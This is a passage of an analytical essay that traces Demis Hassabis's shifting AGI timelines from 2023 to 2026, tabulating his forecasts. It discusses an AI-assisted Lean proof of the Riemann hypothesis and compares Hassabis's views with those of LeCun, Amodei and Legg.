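The Riemann hypothesis, another of the Millennium Prize problems, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. A smooth formula gives a good estimate of how many primes there are up to any number x, and the hypothesis is equivalent to saying that the error never grows much faster than √x. Up to a trillion, the error would be at most about a million in a count of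 some 38 billion.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November that he had found with Claude. He published it only in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thought it was probably longer than all the Lean code people had ever written. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate checkers had accepted the proof.

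These results show that AI can now prove some of the hardest and most important statements mathematicians have posed, not only problems people had neglected. They provide little evidence about whether AI can pose good conjectures, because people chose both problems long ago. That choice isn't evidence that AI can't pose them, since companies go after famous problems because everyone will recognise a success.

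The line between the two is also less clear than Hassabis suggests. In the account Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the right place to try them in the full problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." An older proof of a related theorem had relied on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function hits zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that carry information from one area of number theory to another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have √X links. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

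Nobody had given Claude that step as a problem. The idea was new and surprising, even though it served an old goal, and is best described as invention on a small scale. In this account, Claude did not decide that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving or find the first approach. Hassabis could fairly reply that Einstein did both for general relativity.

Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three new results by how "digested" they were and put the Riemann proof last. Two months earlier, *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) had argued that proofs were only ever a proxy for human understanding, and that mathematicians should give more credit for explanations that make an idea feel natural. The Riemann proof may become readable fairly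 quickly. Within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But general relativity changed physics because other people could learn and use it, so a system that meets Hassabis's standard would probably have to explain its ideas as well as come up with them.

Testing whether AI can pose a great conjecture will be much harder than testing whether it can prove one. Lean can check a proof in a day, but the value of a conjecture depends on what mathematicians discover while working on it, and they have worked on Riemann's for more than 160 years. If a model had posed an equally deep question in November 2026, nobody could yet be sure of its depth. Posing conjectures is therefore on the far side of the chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe, and without a quick test, the ability is hard to train as well as to measure.

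Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the race to build AI, draws a more worrying conclusion, which Mowshowitz also quotes. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. If he is right, systems that are good only at checkable work might help build successors that are good at the rest. The rejected CRUX papers suggest that AI research as a whole is not yet that checkable, though parts of it, such as making a training program run faster, clearly are.

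### One or two breakthroughs, or a dead end

At Davos, Hassabis guessed that AGI would need "one or two more big breakthroughs". He said that making existing methods larger and better might be enough, but that he would bet against it if pushed. Either way, he expected foundation models to be a key component of the final system.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, doubts that language models belong in an AGI system at all. In Hassabis's summary, LeCun thinks they are a dead end. LeCun has long argued that a system trained to predict words won't learn how the physical world behaves, however large it gets. He would rather build systems that learn from video and other sensory data, predict what will happen next in abstract terms, and use those predictions to plan.

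Hassabis and LeCun both think that AGI needs world models and real planning, and both doubt that training on more text will produce them. But Hassabis would add the missing parts to a foundation model that already learns from images and video as well as text, while LeCun would start from a different kind of system.

The proofs of 2026 support Hassabis's view, because a technology that has just helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis is hard to call a dead end. LeCun's position can still be defended, since mathematics is done in symbols, where a language model should be at its best, and the proofs don't show whether such a model could run a kitchen. But they weaken the broader claim that predicting words can't lead to serious reasoning. They also fit Hassabis's fondness for hybrid systems. AlphaGo combined a neural network with a search program, and Claude's proof came from a language model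 combined with a proof checker that accepts no mistakes.

His estimate of one or two breakthroughs is harder to defend. He has named at least five gaps, and The Decoder reported that he thought "several major advances" were still necessary and that the gains from scaling were "a bit less" than they had been at first. One or two breakthroughs would be enough only if each closed several gaps. That could happen, since a reliable world model would make long-term planning much easier, and a method for continual learning might solve most of the memory problem and let a system correct its own elementary mistakes. It is less obvious how either would help with invention, because a system could remember everything and predict the physical world perfectly without being able to identify which questions are worth asking.

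## How his forecast has moved

Hassabis traces his forecast back to 2010, the year he co-founded DeepMind. In *Demis Hassabis*, an April 2026 interview on the 20VC podcast, he recalled that Shane Legg used to write blog posts predicting when AGI would arrive. They extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithms and estimated that it would take about twenty years, until around 2030. At the time of the interview, Hassabis thought they were "pretty much on track".

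Legg's posts are still online, so anyone can check that the estimate is as old as Hassabis says. Checking whether DeepMind is on track is much harder, because nobody knows how much work remains.

By May 2023 he was less definite. Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*, quoted him predicting "very capable, very general systems in the next few years". This was not quite a forecast of AGI, and it had come true by 2026. He also said human-level AI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away", a forecast that can't be proved wrong before 2033.

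### The forecasts since 2023

Press reports often change his numbers. In June 2025 he told WIRED that there was "maybe a 50 percent chance" of AGI in the next five to ten years. Burleigh (2025), in *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*, put only the nearer number in the headline and left out the 50%. In January 2026 heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* made the forecast sound later by reporting "five to ten years at the earliest". The automatic transcript of his Stanford talk that May has "20, 30 plus or minus a year", which looks like twenty or thirty years. He meant the year 2030, since he gave the same date in Axios's *DeepMind CEO: AI agents are a "practice run" for AGI* (2026).

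His estimates in 2025 were not unusually early. That March, The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade* reported that he expected AGI in five to ten years. At the time, the median user of the forecasting site Metaculus expected it by 2030.

| Date | Occasion | What he said | Dates implied | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Wall Street Journal festival, reported by Bove | "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | By 2033 | None |
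| January 2025 | Interview with Kantrowitz | "probably three to five years away" | January 2028 to January 2030 | January 2029 |
| Early 2025 | Paris panel, as its moderator recalled it in the World Economic Forum transcript | A 50% chance by the end of the decade | Even odds by about 2030 | None |
| March 2025 | DeepMind's London office, reported by The Decoder | Five to ten years | March 2030 to March 2035 | September 2032 |
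| June 2025 | WIRED interview | "maybe a 50 percent chance" in five to ten years | June 2030 to June 2035 | Depends on the reading |
| January 2026 | Davos, World Economic Forum transcript | "five to 10 years away" | January 2031 to January 2036 | July 2033 |
| February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit | Five to eight years | February 2031 to February 2034 | August 2032 |
| April 2026 | 20VC podcast, reported by The Decoder | A "very good chance" within five years | By April 2031 | None |
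| May 2026 | Stanford, published by McDowell | 2030 "plus or minus a year" | 2029 to 2031 | 2030 |
| July 2026 | Essay by Hassabis | "probably only a few short years away" | No dates | None |
| October 2026 | Wall Street Journal interview, reported by Kanchwala | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 | April 2029 |

### How much was just time passing

In January 2025 Hassabis said AGI was three to five years away. In October 2026, 21 months later, he said two to three years. An unchanged forecast would by then have been about one and a quarter to three and a quarter years, so his new forecast is narrower but falls within that range.

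The Paper's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026), a Chinese news report, called Hassabis's October 2026 forecast his most urgent so far. That forecast gave the shortest time until AGI of any he had made, but its range of dates lies entirely inside the January 2025 range, and its midpoint is three months later.

His estimate did not change steadily between those two forecasts. In early 2025 the midpoint went from January 2029 to September 2032, a delay of almost four years in two months. In January 2026 he still said five to ten years, which pushed the implied dates back another ten months. Between January and October 2026, the midpoint fell from seven and a half years away to two and a half. Nine months of that drop was time passing, so the forecast date itself moved four and a quarter years earlier.

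The most recent change was smaller. Kanchwala calls the trajectory "disputed" because the Wall Street Journal gave Hassabis's earlier 2026 forecast as three to five years, while other outlets reported longer windows from Davos and India. The dates of the statements resolve most of the dispute. Hassabis spoke at Davos in January and in India in February, and "three to five years" is a fair conversion of what he said at Stanford in May. Between May and his latest forecast, the midpoint fell from four years away to two and a half. Five months of that drop was time passing, and about thirteen months was a real change.

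These midpoints are more precise than anything Hassabis said. At Davos in January 2026, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, reminded him that he had given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the decade, and he replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline". Later in the conversation he described his timeline as five to ten years, which would put AGI in 2031 at the earliest. Three months later, he said "Not really" when the 20VC interviewer asked whether his view had changed over time.

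Hassabis probably used "five to ten years" loosely, for a forecast centred on the early 2030s or slightly before. If so, some of the swings in the table were only changes in wording, and his forecast moved by less than four years during 2026. It still clearly changed between May and October, because 2030 went from the centre of his range to outside it.

### What "a 50 percent chance" meant

The WIRED forecast is ambiguous even taken literally. Hassabis might have meant a 50% chance that AGI would arrive between 2030 and 2035, which excludes the chance that it would arrive sooner. If he put that chance at 20%, his odds of AGI by 2035 would have been 70%.

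He might instead have meant a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2035, which leaves an equal chance that it arrives later or never. Or he might have meant that the odds would reach 50% between 2030 and 2035, without being sure when.

The Paris forecast helps to choose between these readings. If Hassabis still thought there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, another 50% for the next five years would make it certain by 2035, which is far more than he was claiming. If the total was still only 50% by 2035, AGI would have no chance of arriving in the five years after 2030. So he probably meant that the odds would reach 50% near the start of the range.

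His April 2026 forecast has a clear deadline but no clear probability. A "very good chance" within five years could mean 60% or 90%.

### Why he moved it forward

In May 2026 Hassabis told Levin that AI agents had become "genuinely useful in people's workflows" that year, and that several things were coming together sooner than he had expected. He told Axios he was more confident the industry had found the right technical path. He also described "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers more productive and so help them build better AI.

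These are reasonable grounds for an earlier date, especially since he could watch the progress in his own lab. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (February 2026), he predicted that people would really start to see agents taking on whole tasks by the end of the year. By May he thought it was happening. If progress keeps coming sooner than he predicts, he should bring his later dates forward too.

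But coding agents are strongest where results are easy to check. At Davos Hassabis had said that this made coding and mathematics easier to automate than natural science, where testing a prediction may require an experiment. Better coding agents could still bring AGI closer by speeding up AI research. In January, however, he said it was unknown whether AI could fully take over its own improvement, and that in some fields this might require AGI first.

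On the 20VC podcast, Hassabis called computing power the biggest bottleneck, because researchers need it to test new ideas as well as to train larger models. An idea that works in a small experiment may fail in a full-sized system, so a lab may have to wait for enough chips to test its ideas at that scale.

The reasons for the October change are less clear. According to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), Hassabis told Ben Cohen of the Wall Street Journal that his forecasts were getting nearer. The Paper gave Isomorphic Labs' progress as one reason and mentioned the company's plans to start human trials. That would be weak evidence about AGI, because Isomorphic builds specialised systems for designing drugs. The mathematical results of September and October may have influenced him more, though he had said long before that solving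 famous problems would not be enough for AGI.

### The "foothills of the singularity"

Hassabis closed his appearance at Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying that people would look back and realise they had been standing in "the foothills of the singularity". The singularity usually means a hypothetical point at which AI starts to improve itself faster than people can understand or control, as Benjamin Larsen explains in the World Economic Forum transcript.

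Hassabis told Levin that the singularity was the new human era that AGI would bring, and that "foothills" meant there was still a lot of work to do. He was describing how much AGI would change, and did not mean that AI was about to escape human control.

He later admitted to Axios that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative". He wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare more urgently. This is a reason not to read too much into his vaguer phrases, but it doesn't show that he exaggerated the date, since he was also saying 2030, the same year he and Legg had arrived at in 2010. He used "foothills" again in his July essay, along with "a few short years", while arguing for a new body to test advanced AI models. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he wanted that body running before the end of the year. Someone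 trying to get governments to act quickly has a reason to emphasise the early end of his range.

### Short dates and unsolved problems

In January 2025 Hassabis listed several important abilities that AI still lacked, then said AGI was probably three to five years away. It is hard to see how he could be confident of both, because researchers have worked on some of these problems, including hierarchical planning, for decades, and the list may be incomplete.

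Forecasting each problem separately makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose AGI needs five advances, and each has an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2029. If they are independent, the chance of getting all five is only about 33% (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). For a 50% chance overall, each advance would need a chance of about 87%.

Hassabis could reply that the problems are not independent, because one discovery might solve several. The leading labs also have far more money and computing power than earlier researchers had, as well as AI tools that help with the work. One item on his January 2025 list, plain reasoning, had become much less of a problem within a year.

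This is a fair reply, but it would be more convincing if his list of gaps had become shorter as his date got closer. In April 2026 he still named most of the same gaps as in January, though his forecast had moved from AGI in five to ten years to a very good chance of it within five.

Hassabis narrowed his range from five years in January 2026 to one year by October. The width of the new range is harder to defend than its date. Faster progress is a good reason to expect AGI sooner, but to justify a one-year range he would also need to know how long the remaining discoveries will take.

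### His interests and his uncertainty

The head of an AI lab can benefit from saying that AGI is near, because the claim attracts investors, researchers and political attention. Hassabis told Fortune that DeepMind had to succeed commercially to fund its research and give away tools such as AlphaFold. His other company, Isomorphic, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, according to The Paper.

Commercial interest doesn't explain his forecasts very well. For most of 2025 he gave later dates than some of his rivals, even while Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI, though later dates may have suited him because they implied that Google still had time. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz that no lab would reach AGI that year, and he criticised people who hyped the technology for business reasons. He gave his shortest forecast after stepping down as chief executive in August 2026, although as Alphabet's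 chief scientist he still had a stake in Google DeepMind's success.

At Stanford, Hassabis said that some of his peers were "way too certain" and that raising money might be behind some of their messages. In his July essay, he wrote that nobody knew for sure what would happen and that even the experts disagreed. The Decoder reported that he considered AI "a bit overhyped" in the short term but underappreciated over about ten years.

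His complaint at Stanford was mainly about predictions of how AI would affect society, so it doesn't directly contradict his own forecasts. Still, "plus or minus a year" is a very confident estimate for something that may need several new discoveries. On the 20VC podcast he said he had a probability distribution for when AGI will arrive, and his odds for a few particular years would be more useful than another range.

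### Amodei and Legg

According to Kanchwala, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, already expected in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" in two to three years, or between January 2027 and January 2028. Hassabis gave the same number of years 21 months later, so his dates are also 21 months later.

Hassabis and Amodei were forecasting slightly different things. A system could be better than almost everyone at almost everything and still not match Einstein, so it would not necessarily meet Hassabis's definition of AGI. Amodei has also used a higher standard. In Paris in early 2025, he predicted that by 2026 or 2027 a model would be able to do everything a human could, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. At Davos a year later, he still thought that prediction would not be far off.

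Amodei had a shorter timeline than Hassabis because he thought models good at coding and AI research would help build their successors, which would then improve even faster. He thought their disagreement was over how quickly this would happen. He also said he preferred Hassabis's timeline because it would give people more time to deal with the risks.

Legg's latest forecast is for an easier milestone, "Minimal AGI", which he defines as a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, published by Digg in November 2026, reported that he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate. Minimal AGI is close to what Hassabis calls "typical human intelligence", which Hassabis doesn't count as AGI.

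Both forecasts could therefore be right, but only if progress were very fast. If Minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, AI would have to get from the abilities of a typical person to those of Einstein and Mozart within ten to twenty-two months.
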